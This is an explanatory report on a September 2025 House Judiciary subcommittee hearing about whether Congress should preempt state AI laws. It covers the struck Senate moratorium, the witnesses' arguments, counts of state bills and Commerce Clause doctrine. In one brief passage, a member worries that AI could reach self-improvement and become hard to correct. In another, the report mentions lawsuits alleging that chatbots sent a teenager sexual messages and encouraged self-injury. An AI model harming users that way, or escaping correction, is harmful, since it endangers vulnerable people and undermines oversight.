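# "AI at a Crossroads": the September 2025 House Judiciary hearing on federal preemption of state AI laws

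## What was the hearing about, and who took part?

On 18 September 2025 a subcommittee of the US House Judiciary Committee met to discuss whether Congress should override state laws on artificial intelligence. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, chaired the hearing, and most of the examples came from California. The hearing's full title was "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?", and the House Judiciary Committee printed the transcript as *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). The members and the four witnesses argued about several possible federal statutes rather than a single bill, and it isn't always clear which one a speaker had in mind.

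Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state law cannot be enforced if it conflicts with federal law or if Congress expressly preempts it. Congress can set a national minimum that states may exceed, or it can bar states from regulating a subject at all. In this dispute, a "moratorium" meant a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws for a set number of years, with or without federal rules to replace them.

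Common law is the law that judges make through decided cases, including negligence and much of product liability. Parents who have sued chatbot companies over harm to their children have relied on it. A broadly worded federal statute can displace common law as well as laws passed by state legislatures, unless Congress includes a savings clause, which specifies the state laws or lawsuits that the statute leaves in place. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. These models are expensive to train, and developers usually release one version for everybody, so one state's rule about training can affect users in all the others.

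### The moratorium of 2025

Eleven weeks before the hearing, the Senate rejected an attempt to preempt state AI laws. The attempt began in the House version of President Trump's tax and spending bill, in a section that gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems. Subsection (c) of that section, as published by the U.S. Congress, would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". States could still have passed such laws, but they could not have enforced them or the ones they already had.

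The term "automated decision system" covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making", including much software that few people would call AI. The Senate drafts kept the term, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to its breadth. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she warned that states might lose oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rate models.

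The House text did have exceptions. States could still enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. They could also enforce a law that met three conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline things like permits and procurement for it.
- It placed no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax, for instance) unless federal law imposed the requirement, or a general law imposed it equally on comparable systems without AI.
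- Any fee it charged was reasonable and based on cost.

The word "and" joins these conditions, so, read literally, a general consumer-protection law did not qualify merely by treating AI like everything else. Its main purpose also had to be promoting AI, which is not the purpose of consumer-protection laws. A defender of the text could reply that a general law does not "regulate" AI models and so is not covered by the ban. That may be right, but courts would have had to decide it case by case.

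The criminal-penalty exception and the phrase about interstate commerce were late changes, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

The Senate took up the moratorium as part of a bill moving under reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The Byrd Rule restricts the use of reconciliation for provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget. Senators led by Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. A state would accept a "temporary pause" in enforcement to remain eligible for additional funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for extending internet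 access.

Senators disagreed about how much money this put at stake. Cruz's office said that a state that regulated AI would lose only its share of a new $500 million fund, according to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025). Cantwell argued in a memo that the whole $42.45 billion program was at risk. She used Utah as an example. Under her reading, the state could not have passed its $317 million allocation on to broadband companies without first certifying that it would not enforce its AI laws.

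Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, took a middle position. They read the funding condition as covering only new money, but a separate clause let the Commerce Department take back grants from a state that broke the pause, without distinguishing new grants from old ones. A state that accepted any part of the $500 million and later broke the pause, even unintentionally, could have lost all its grants. They also thought that private parties could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its laws, so leniency from the Commerce Department would not have protected states much.

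The U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program* was a last compromise meant to answer critics. It shortened the pause to five years and limited the clawback to states that had taken some of the new money, though it still did not specify which of their grants could be clawed back. The exceptions looked much more like a proper savings clause. They listed laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, as well as "a body of common law". Because "or" had replaced the crucial "and", a general law no longer had to promote AI to qualify.

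But the general law also had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", and critics thought this phrase would have put enforcement of any AI rule in doubt, according to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, spoke of "problems with the language", and Cruz withdrew the compromise.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell to strike section 40012, which contained the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, as Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported, and the Senate then passed the larger bill 51 to 50. At the September hearing Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called the result a "spectacular rejection". But not all 99 senators opposed preemption. Cruz, for example, voted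 to strike the provision once the compromise had collapsed.

A letter from 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, is better evidence of Republican resistance. They sent it on 27 June to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson. The governors praised the rest of the bill but objected that it would strip states of the power to regulate AI without a thoughtful public debate, which they called "the antithesis of what our founders envisioned". The printed record of the hearing mistakenly names Hank Johnson, the Georgia Democrat, as an addressee; the exhibit list on House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads* page correctly names the Speaker. Opponents also included 40 state attorneys general and groups as politically far apart as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's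 *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's office.

The idea came back within the month. In late July the White House released its AI Action Plan, which, according to StateScoop's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*, proposed to revoke federal funds for states with "burdensome" AI rules. Such a plan cannot preempt state laws by itself, so Issa concluded in his opening statement that the administration needed Congress to legislate. Two days before the hearing, Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican on the subcommittee, had introduced a bill for another temporary moratorium, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025).

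### The members and the witnesses

The Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet met in the Rayburn building that morning. Its jurisdiction over intellectual property helps explain why a hearing on state AI laws kept turning to copyright. The transcript lists all sixteen members as present, nine Republicans and seven Democrats, six of them from California. Not all of them spoke. The record contains no remarks from Baumgartner, who had introduced a moratorium bill two days earlier.

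Hank Johnson was the ranking member, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee. Jamie Raskin of Maryland, who held the same position on the full committee, gave his opening statement after the witnesses had given theirs. Lou Correa, a California Democrat from outside the subcommittee, spoke during time given to him by Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican. Several parents sat behind the witnesses. Their children had died or suffered serious harm after using chatbots or other online services. One of the parents, Megan Garcia, had testified at a Senate hearing on chatbots that same week.

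Two of the four witnesses argued for preemption. Kevin Frazier, the AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, wanted only the federal government to regulate the training of frontier models, with states regulating the use of AI. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Congress for a national framework and had supported the summer's moratorium. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis and co-director of its Cordell Institute, opposed broad preemption but told Lieu that he would welcome a reasonable federal AI statute even though it would displace some state law. His written testimony (Richards, 2025) drew on research with Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University and Ryan Durrie of Washington University.

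David Bray's position on preemption is less clear. He chaired the Loomis Accelerator at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, and had earlier run information technology for a bioterrorism program at the Centers for Disease Control. *AI Hearings* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Akin, groups him with Thierer and Frazier as a Republican witness who argued for preemption, but he mentioned neither preemption nor state law in his spoken statement.

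Bray argued that "AI" covers methods with quite different risks, and that policy should reflect those differences. He said computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules written by specialists) behave fairly predictably, while generative AI does not. He therefore thought it more pragmatic to update existing laws for particular fields than to write sweeping new ones, and suggested starting with the Privacy Act of 1974 and HIPAA, the federal law on health information. His model for cooperation was Health Level Seven, a nonprofit whose open standard lets different electronic health-record systems exchange data. He wanted something similar for AI in medicine, so that doctors would not end up with systems that cannot share information.

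Bray also had hopes for federated learning, in which a model learns from data where it is already stored, so nobody has to hand over a copy. A musician could let a developer train on a set of recordings on agreed terms and be paid for it. When Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican, asked about the mistakes of the early internet, Bray answered that lawmakers should adjust the law for harmful applications and avoid limiting the underlying technology. His answer is close to Frazier's distinction between development and use, which may be why Akin counted Bray and Frazier together. But Bray also agreed with Issa that a person harmed by AI must be able to sue under state law if federal law offers no remedy. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who saw a problem with preempting state laws before a replacement was ready, praised his advice on sector-by-sector updates.

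### The title and the record

"Californication" is an old and slightly rude word for the spread of California's habits, in this case regulation, to the rest of the country. In his opening statement, Issa described his state as both the home of innovation and its "new bastion of regulation", a rival to the European Union.

Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, took "a little bit of exception" to the hearing's title. She pointed out that California had the world's fourth-largest economy and 32 of the top 50 AI companies, so it must be doing something right. She did not defend everything the state's legislators had tried, and recalled criticizing an earlier California AI bill for overreaching on national security. Issa answered that both halves of the title reflected California being the home of the innovation behind AI. That is a generous reading, since the title sets "Californication"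 against a nationwide strategy. He also agreed with Lofgren's main point, that preemption "without a solution" would not be well received. Miller (2025), in *US House panel divided on 'Californication' of AI regulation, blocking state laws*, quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's response to the hearing as "bring it on".

Each side also put documents in the record. Issa submitted letters from Engine, a coalition of startups, and from Americans for Prosperity on the benefits and risks of fifty separate state regimes. He added two Politico articles on the dispute between California and Washington, the AI Action Plan, and Vice President Vance's February speech in Paris.

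The Democrats submitted material from outside their party. Hank Johnson entered the Republican governors' letter, a statement against the moratorium from the startup Bria AI, and the *Leadership Conference Letter for the Record Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on AI* (2025) from The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition. Deborah Ross of North Carolina added a letter from the Council for Innovation Promotion expressing concern about a moratorium, and Lofgren added a letter from California's privacy agency. After the hearing, Issa sent written questions to Thierer, Frazier and Bray; the record lists none for Richards.

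Issa's exhibits also included the text of H.R. 10550, a House bill dated 20 December 2024. Both exhibit lists give only its number, but it is very probably the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (PADRA), Issa's own bill on AI imitations of a person's face or voice. In closing, he said that PADRA dealt with deepfakes and digital likenesses and called it "an element today", and no other exhibit fits that remark. Neither the transcript nor the lists explicitly link PADRA to H.R. 10550.

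At the start of the hearing, Issa told members that this was "perhaps the last in a long series of AI hearings" before several bills went to markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He asked members to ask questions relevant to legislation, but he did not say which bills he meant. The only one he later named as ready to advance was PADRA, which he described as a bill about digital likenesses, without mentioning state AI laws.

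## What was the case for overriding state AI laws?

Adam Thierer told the subcommittee that Congress could either try again to pass a moratorium like the one the Senate had struck out in July, or preempt particular kinds of state law and leave the rest alone. He, Kevin Frazier and the Republican members who sided with them gave reasons that don't all support the same statute. For instance, a startup's legal bills mostly come from different laws than the ones Frazier wanted to stop.

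### The cost of complying

*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025) counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Issa also used the figure of 1,000 and added that all fifty states "have implemented some form of AI regulation".

That addition was wrong. All fifty states introduced AI bills in 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures that Governing published, but 12 had not yet enacted any AI legislation, according to a Council of State Governments report cited by Government Technology (2025). *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* (Casper, 2025) reported that, the day before Issa's hearing, a Brookings researcher told a different House subcommittee that 38 states had enacted more than 100 measures since January.

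The word "pending" was also out of date. Thierer's footnote for the thousand bills cites an article he and Frazier published in May, and most legislatures had adjourned by mid-September. About a tenth of the year's bills became law. An official of the National Conference of State Legislatures put the number at roughly 100 out of 1,000, according to PYMNTS (2025), and MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* gives a share just under 11 percent. Governors signed 68 bills on deepfakes, most of them about sexual images, so deepfakes probably account for more than half of the new laws.

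The totals depend heavily on what one counts as an AI bill. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a Consumer Federation of America fact-check published for the hearing, found 1,065 bills and 219 new laws in a Vanderbilt University database with very broad criteria. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. It found 210, of which governors had signed eleven by October, with nine more awaiting a decision. In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, estimated that about 40 percent of the supposed AI bills were not really about AI, and that perhaps 40 a year matter for frontier development, most of which will also fail.

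Winters and Weiland also tried to show that the big Democratic states were not in charge. By their count, 62 percent of the new laws came from states that Trump had won, and California ranked only twelfth. But their data stopped on 11 August, before Governor Newsom had acted on the bills that California's legislature passed at the end of its session. According to Gluck and colleagues, the share of enacted bills introduced by Republican legislators was close to 75 percent earlier in the year but fell to about 41 percent after California signed its "large wave". In any case, Thierer was complaining about the big states' influence, and one California law on frontier models could matter more to the industry than a dozen laws in North Dakota.

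The number of state AI bills has kept growing. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports over 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., by March 2026. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* gives a later count of more than 1,500 bills.

Lance Gooden asked how a patchwork of state laws affects new companies. Frazier said that changing a privacy policy might cost a small business $6,000 in outside legal fees, out of $55,000 in "monthly revenue and operational expenses". He credited research by Engine, the startup coalition, and the University of Michigan's Ford School. Engine describes the $55,000 as the money that an average seed-stage startup with outside investors has each month to cover all its expenses. The Michigan research appears to be the project on the Ford School's *State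 Data Privacy Laws* page, for which one student interviewed startups in 2022 and 2023. Both the project and the $6,000 figure concern privacy laws.

Six thousand dollars is 11 percent of one month's budget but less than 1 percent of a year's, so the burden depends on how often a company must pay it. Engine makes a larger and more relevant claim in *New research shows state privacy patchwork costs startups hundreds of thousands*, which puts startups' privacy compliance costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and attributes much of that to duplicated work that does nothing for users' privacy. Engine is a coalition that lobbies for startups and wants a single federal privacy law, but it's believable that a firm without a lawyer on staff suffers most from having to read several statutes on the same subject.

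That much probably carries over to AI, but the amounts don't. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself as a machine could cost less than rewriting a privacy policy, and a yearly bias audit could cost far more. The proposed remedy also doesn't fit the company in this story. A company with $55,000 a month buys access to someone else's frontier model rather than training its own, and the state laws that affect it concern things like hiring software, customer data and chatbots. Frazier wanted to leave the regulation of such uses to the states. Preempting state rules on frontier training would help this company only indirectly, if at all, through cheaper or earlier models.

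Thierer's better argument on behalf of small firms was that states define key terms differently. He pointed to "high risk" AI, "consequential decision" and even "artificial intelligence", and to the growing list of regulated parties, which includes developers, deployers, distributors and integrators. A startup has to work out which of these it is in each state before it can know what the law requires. Gluck and colleagues, who were not campaigning for preemption, also call definitional uncertainty a core challenge. Thierer could also quote three Democratic governors. Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried about a "patchwork quilt of regulations", Kathy Hochul of New York doubted that differing state rules would inspire innovation, and Jared Polis of Colorado had asked Congress to override state AI laws like the one he had signed.

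### One model for the whole country

Hank Johnson began his opening statement by describing his drive home to Georgia, on which the speed limit changes at state lines. A driver can slow down at the border, but Frazier (2025) argued in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* that a lab training a frontier model can't make a similar adjustment. A training run may last several months and requires so much data and computing power that no lab could afford fifty of them. A training rule in one state would therefore bind people elsewhere who had no vote on it.

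This seems right for training. But developers also adjust a model after training, with filters, standing instructions and age checks, and they can vary many of these by the user's location. A state rule on how a chatbot talks to children doesn't have to change what a child in another state sees. A requirement to file a safety report in Sacramento doesn't change the model, although Frazier would answer that paperwork can delay a release for everybody.

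Frazier also thought that the Constitution already forbids much of this. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long inferred from it a limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even where Congress has not legislated. It mainly prevents states from favoring their own businesses over those of other states. Under the Supreme Court's decision in Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), a court can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits.

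Frazier relied on National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows confined in very small pens, and nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. The producers conceded that the law did not favor California farmers, but argued that it was invalid because its practical effect was to control farming outside the state. All nine justices refused to adopt a rule against such extraterritorial effects. The Court also rejected the producers' Pike claim, five to four, though the five disagreed about why. Some thought that judges cannot weigh animal welfare against money, and others thought that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Six justices still left room for Pike claims in other cases.

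According to Frazier, cases like Ross "do not permit" state rules that may deny all Americans access to a good because of one state's preferences. The Court did not hold that in Ross. The pork producers challenging California's law lost, and at most the decision suggests that a challenger facing a heavier burden might win. Frazier argued that AI is such a case because the pork law did not force farmers to change their whole production process, and "a pig is a pig" whatever the size of its pen. But the producers had alleged something quite similar to what he says about AI. Cuts from one animal are sold in many states, so they expected to have to raise pigs to California's standard for the whole country. That persuaded four justices, one short of a majority, to let the Pike claim go ahead.

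An AI developer might do better, since a training run is harder to divide than a herd. But it would have to challenge a particular law and show that the burden clearly outweighed the benefits, which would be hard to do for a law that mostly requires disclosure. Many of the leading labs are also in California, and when the state regulates what a company does in San Francisco, it is regulating conduct within its own borders, even if the product is then used in other states. Frazier's appeal to the "equal sovereignty" of the states doesn't solve these problems. One of the cases he cited for it, Shelby County v. Holder, was about Congress treating states unequally in voting law, not about one state's influence on another.

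Congress, however, can preempt state AI laws under its own commerce power without relying on this doctrine, and Thierer said it should not wait for the courts. Frazier's reading matters more if Congress does nothing. He also asked for a new right for people outside a state to sue over the extraterritorial effects of its AI rules, which would hardly be necessary if Ross already protected them from those effects.

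Ted Lieu, who opposed the moratorium, raised the practical problem of complying with different state laws. He asked Neil Richards how a company with a single language model could cope if one state required no testing, another required testing, a third listed 27 areas to test, and a fourth listed 35 and specified what the company must disclose. Richards conceded that it "would be very challenging" and said he would welcome a reasonable federal statute.

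He may have conceded too much. The state that requires no testing doesn't forbid it, so it creates no difficulty. If all 27 areas are also among the 35, the company tests 35 and fills in two sets of forms. If the lists share only 20 areas, it has to test 42. That costs more, and with 17 states it could cost a lot more, but the company can obey all of these laws at once with the same model. Many of the disclosure rules that Gluck and colleagues describe can be combined in the same way. A Utah law requires mental health chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Draft regulations in New Jersey would require companies that profile people automatically to explain what data they use and let people opt out, and a company covered by both could comply with both.

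If two states' rules contradict each other, a company can't comply with both, however much it spends. In the classic example, Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines (1959), Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, and the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law. The equivalent for AI would be one state requiring models to refuse certain questions and another forbidding them to refuse. Even then, a developer might be able to have its model answer differently in each state, unless the rules governed training. Adler had asked critics of state regulation to point to actual contradictions instead of implying them with a count of bills. Speakers at the hearing often called state laws "conflicting" or "contradictory", but nobody in the House Judiciary Committee's transcript names two laws that a company could not obey together.

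There is still a case for preemption, because the strictest state in effect sets the rules for the whole country. Thierer wrote that firms across the country would have to meet "the most aggressive regulatory baseline", so a state that preferred lighter rules would never get to try them. That is a fair complaint about democracy, and a real harm if the strictest rule is a bad one. But it is a complaint about having one standard, set in California, and is hard to reconcile with the complaint about having fifty, since companies don't face a patchwork to the extent that they follow California's rules everywhere.

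### Europe and China

Issa said that Americans innovate, the Chinese duplicate and Europeans regulate. He argued that the United States had to stay months or even years ahead of China's copying, and could not do so with conflicting state laws. Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, had visited Europe the month before with Kiley and the full committee's chair, Jim Jordan. He relayed complaints he had heard there from businesses that the EU tends to regulate conduct before any harm has occurred, and asked Thierer what would happen if America did the same.

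Thierer replied that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies by market value were American and only two European, although the two economies had been about even in the early 1990s. He said Europe had committed "technological suicide" by treating innovators as guilty until proven innocent. He gave no source for the figures, and they are not in his written statement. R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, his employer's summary of the hearing, later applied them to the largest AI companies instead.

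Lofgren's count of 32 leading AI companies in California seems to weaken the case for overriding state laws. Lieu made that argument explicitly, listing Apple, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia and saying that California "does pretty darn well with the laws that we have".

Neither count measures the effect of regulation. The biggest technology companies took decades to grow, with the help of venture capital, universities, immigrant engineers and a huge home market, and most were already giants before Europe adopted its recent digital laws or California considered its AI bills. California might have been more successful with fewer rules, and Europe might have produced few large technology firms whatever its rules. Separating the effect of regulation from these other influences would require comparing similar companies before and after a law took effect, or on either side of a border.

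Frazier's footnotes do cite one such study, a 2022 working paper by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues on Google's app store. They found that about a third of apps disappeared after the EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. This is much better evidence that regulation can hurt small developers. But the GDPR applies across the whole EU, as does the Digital Markets Act, the competition law that annoyed Fitzgerald. Europe's experience is therefore a warning about demanding rules, including federal ones, but it isn't evidence that fifty sets of rules are worse than one.

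The claims about China were mostly predictions. No witness identified an American model that a state law had delayed. Frazier wrote only that vague and contradictory laws in California, Colorado and New York "may thwart" progress by forcing labs to change their training schedules. Issa himself suggested in his opening statement that other factors matter at least as much in the race with China, including chips, electricity and whether foreign students stay after they graduate.

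### Security, expertise and the federal alternative

Frazier's main example of a national danger was biological weapons. He said that AI has made them easier to create and use, and that defenses have not kept up. He cited an August 2025 paper by Jonathan and Tal Feldman, who concluded that the technical tools for catching such threats rest on unfounded assumptions and that the country should prepare for synthetic pathogens that go undetected. Frazier argued that this places frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under the national government.

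It is easy to accept that the risk is "squarely" a federal matter, since an epidemic that starts in Texas won't stay there, but calling it "exclusively" federal needs a further argument. If a model could help somebody make a pathogen, that is a reason to regulate such models, and in September 2025 no federal statute required developers to test for the danger. Frazier wanted Congress to fill that gap. But a law that only removed state rules would leave the public less protected against the risk he described, unless those rules slowed the work on defenses, as he feared.

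Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, doubted that his former colleagues in the state legislature could regulate AI well. He said they struggled with building roads and "getting water to come out of hoses". He was also concerned about the technology itself. Models had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, years before most experts had expected it, and Kiley thought that AI might soon pass a threshold, such as improving itself, after which its progress would be very hard to catch or correct. He argued that states can't usefully experiment with something that "we only get one shot at". He wanted them to experiment with AI in schools, transport and government offices, while Congress dealt with the capabilities of the models.

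This argument for preemption is unusual because it starts from a belief that AI could be extremely dangerous. Kiley therefore wanted more federal money for safety and alignment research, which tries to keep AI systems to their intended goals, and he found some "decent ideas" in California's latest bill, such as incident reporting. But if there is only one chance, a federal ban on state safeguards is also risky. Kiley also told members that most policymakers are not kept up to date on what the leading models can do.

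Thierer gave a more specific reason to prefer Washington: state officials lack classified intelligence that may bear on AI safety, as well as technical expertise. If Congress chose preemption over another moratorium, he proposed that it do three things:

- Expressly preempt state regulation of frontier models and the labs that make them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would oversee the safety and security of these models, with extra authority and funding if Congress saw fit.
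- Preempt state laws that try to prevent algorithmic discrimination through compulsory audits or impact assessments, in which a company examines a system for possible harms. Any such duties would have to be federal, and existing federal civil rights law would apply.
- Have NIST and CAISI run a standing working group on whatever was left to both levels of government. It could write common definitions, for example for state laws on child safety.

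States would keep their general laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection, and could regulate AI in areas like policing, schools and elections. Thierer was also open to "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability. He distinguished between AI development and use in much the same way as Frazier. Even Richards saw the states' claim to regulate as strongest for deployment, so the witnesses partly agreed on this point.

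The line between regulating AI development and regulating its use is clear at the extremes. A limit on the computing power used in training concerns development, and a ban on AI grading in public schools concerns use. Other laws are harder to classify. Gluck and colleagues describe a new Illinois law, HB 1806, that restricts how licensed therapists may use AI and prohibits AI therapy without a licensed professional. That looks like a rule about use, in a field that states have always regulated. But Gluck and colleagues note that it may also require developers to build guardrails that keep general-purpose models from offering therapy. Frazier's example of California overreach was a bill about companion chatbots for children, which could just as easily be called a rule about use.

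Thierer's second proposal would preempt some state rules on the use of AI, such as a requirement that an employer audit the hiring software in its workplace. Thierer would preempt that requirement because he objects to rules that apply before anyone has been harmed. His position is coherent, but it depends on when a rule applies rather than on whether it regulates development or use. A statute would have to specify which distinction it adopts, because a court with only the word "development" to interpret could decide the hiring case either way.

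Lofgren doubted that NIST could do what everyone hoped under the plan. She shared Thierer's dislike of the European approach and called NIST widely respected, but said that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, had "eviscerated" it. She gave no figures for the cuts. Thierer's written plan allows for more funding, and he told Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, that CAISI had support from both parties because Biden had created it under another name and Trump had kept it.

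More money would solve only part of the problem, because NIST writes standards and develops measurements, and following its AI guidance is mostly voluntary. To replace a state law that a prosecutor can enforce, Congress would have to give NIST or another agency the power to demand information and punish companies that refuse. Thierer wanted Congress to preempt state frontier AI laws expressly, but he addressed that enforcement power only in a clause about "additional authority".

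## What was the case for keeping state authority?

Neil Richards, the only witness called to argue against preemption, sounded stricter in his written testimony than at the hearing. Richards (2025), in *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*, answered "emphatically" that Congress should not preempt state AI laws at this early stage. Ted Lieu took this to mean that Richards opposed any preemption, until Richards explained that he objected only to broad preemption, not to a reasonable federal statute. Richards also reminded members that Congress can set a national standard and let states exceed it.

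### Definitions and the record of the states

Richards doubted that a general preemption statute could define AI safely. AI is a cluster of changing technologies, he wrote, and companies are building it into nearly every computer system. A ban on regulating AI could therefore become a ban on regulating anything people do with a computer. Some of the harms he listed would have surprised lawmakers a few years earlier, such as children growing emotionally dependent on chatbots, or lawyers citing fake court cases generated by a model. Congress could be sure that more harms would come without knowing what they would be. Richards said that taking power from the states anyway would mean disregarding an obvious risk, which is the legal definition of recklessness.

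States have trouble defining AI too, as Thierer complained, and so would whoever drafted the federal statute Richards hoped for. But a federal mistake would do more damage. If Utah defines AI too broadly in a chatbot law, some companies there face a rule that makes no sense for them, and the legislature can amend it. The same mistake in a federal preemption statute would suspend laws in all fifty states that Congress never meant to touch. This objection is strong against the House moratorium, which covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI. It is weaker against Frazier's proposal, because Congress could define the training of frontier models fairly narrowly, for instance by the computing power used.

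Richards also argued that for thirty years the states had written most of the sensible American rules for the internet while Congress did little. California required websites to post privacy policies, and companies to tell people when their data had leaked. Illinois restricted the use of facial recognition without consent and stopped employers from demanding workers' social media passwords.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), which enforces the state's main privacy law, made a similar argument in the letter Lofgren put in the record. California passed the first data-breach notification law in 2002, and every state now has one. It adopted a comprehensive privacy law in 2018, and nearly 20 states have followed.

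So the states did act first, but if Congress had barred them from acting, the demand for breach notices might have produced a federal law. The fifty breach laws are also the kind of patchwork that Engine's startups complain about. The agency called such worries "overstated" because state privacy laws are "remarkably consistent with one another". That is a better reply to the complaint that state laws contradict each other than to the complaint that they duplicate paperwork. The agency was also defending its own powers.

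The agency asked Congress for a federal "floor, not a ceiling", and counted at least ten federal privacy statutes that let states add protections. One of its examples, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, only partly supports the point, because it also lists subjects on which states may not add requirements. The agency also worried about opt-out rights. More than a dozen states let people opt out of automated processing that feeds into decisions with legal effects, such as those about loans, and the House moratorium might well have suspended those rights.

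### Does law build trust?

Richards called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a myth. He argued that people won't use technology they don't trust, and that law creates that trust. On this view, state privacy laws helped Silicon Valley grow.

Richards supported this with a remark by Brad Smith of Microsoft, an article he had written with Woodrow Hartzog, and a history of Silicon Valley. He offered no data on whether any state law had made people more willing to use a product. His argument has the same weakness as Thierer's comparison with Europe. Richards credited regulation for the growth of American technology companies, which Thierer attributed to light regulation.

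His most concrete example doesn't work well. He told members that without state privacy and security laws, "we would still be afraid to give our credit card numbers to Amazon". But Amazon began selling books online in 1995, seven years before California passed its breach law. A federal law has also limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50 since the early 1970s. That legal protection probably did make people more willing to shop online, which supports his general idea, but it came from Congress.

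The study of Google's app store that Frazier cited is evidence against a strong version of the claim, since the EU's privacy law was also supposed to build trust. Richards acknowledged that too much regulation could be a problem, so he was defending only the right kind of regulation. That position is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle which level of government should write the rules. It is a much stronger argument against a moratorium that replaces state law with nothing than against a good federal statute.

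The startup Bria AI made the same point about trust in commercial terms in its statement for the hearing, "Don't Ban State AI Laws—Let Innovation Compete Fairly", by its executive Vered Horesh. Raskin (2025), in *Ranking Member Raskin’s Opening Statement at Hearing on Federal Preemption*, quoted Bria's warning that a moratorium would remove the rules startups need to "raise capital, form partnerships, and build safely". Raskin added that large companies, unlike small ones, have the lawyers to cope with a legal vacuum. Engine, also speaking for startups, had said nearly the opposite about state rules.

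Bria's business may partly explain its position. Bria AI's *The CLEAR Act* describes the company's approach as licensed data with traceable origins. Rules about training data would probably cost its competitors more than they would cost Bria. Its point about investors may still be right, but the company doesn't speak for startups in general.

### Would a ban on state AI laws stop lawsuits?

Megan Garcia was suing Character Technologies and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who took his own life after months of exchanging messages with a Character.AI chatbot. Hank Johnson told the subcommittee that the chatbot had sent Setzer sexual messages. Other families had sued Character Technologies and OpenAI, relying on common-law claims such as negligence and on state laws against deceptive or unfair trade practices. Congress had passed no AI statute they could sue under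 instead, so losing the state claims could have meant losing the case.

Raskin named other parents who had come. The son of a Texas mother, identified as Jane Doe, suffered severe harm after chatbots encouraged him to injure himself. Kristin Bride's son Carson died in 2020, aged 16. Juliana Arnold's daughter Coco died at 17 of fentanyl poisoning after buying a counterfeit pill online. Neither death is obviously a case about generative AI, since Carson died two years before ChatGPT came out and Coco's death followed a drug sale. But the House moratorium defined automated decision systems broadly enough that a company might have invoked the moratorium in a suit over recommendation software.

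Johnson argued that preempting state AI laws would also preempt common law unless Congress said otherwise. Consumers would return to *caveat emptor* ("buyer beware"), the old rule that left them to inspect products for themselves. He relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 U.S. Supreme Court decision.

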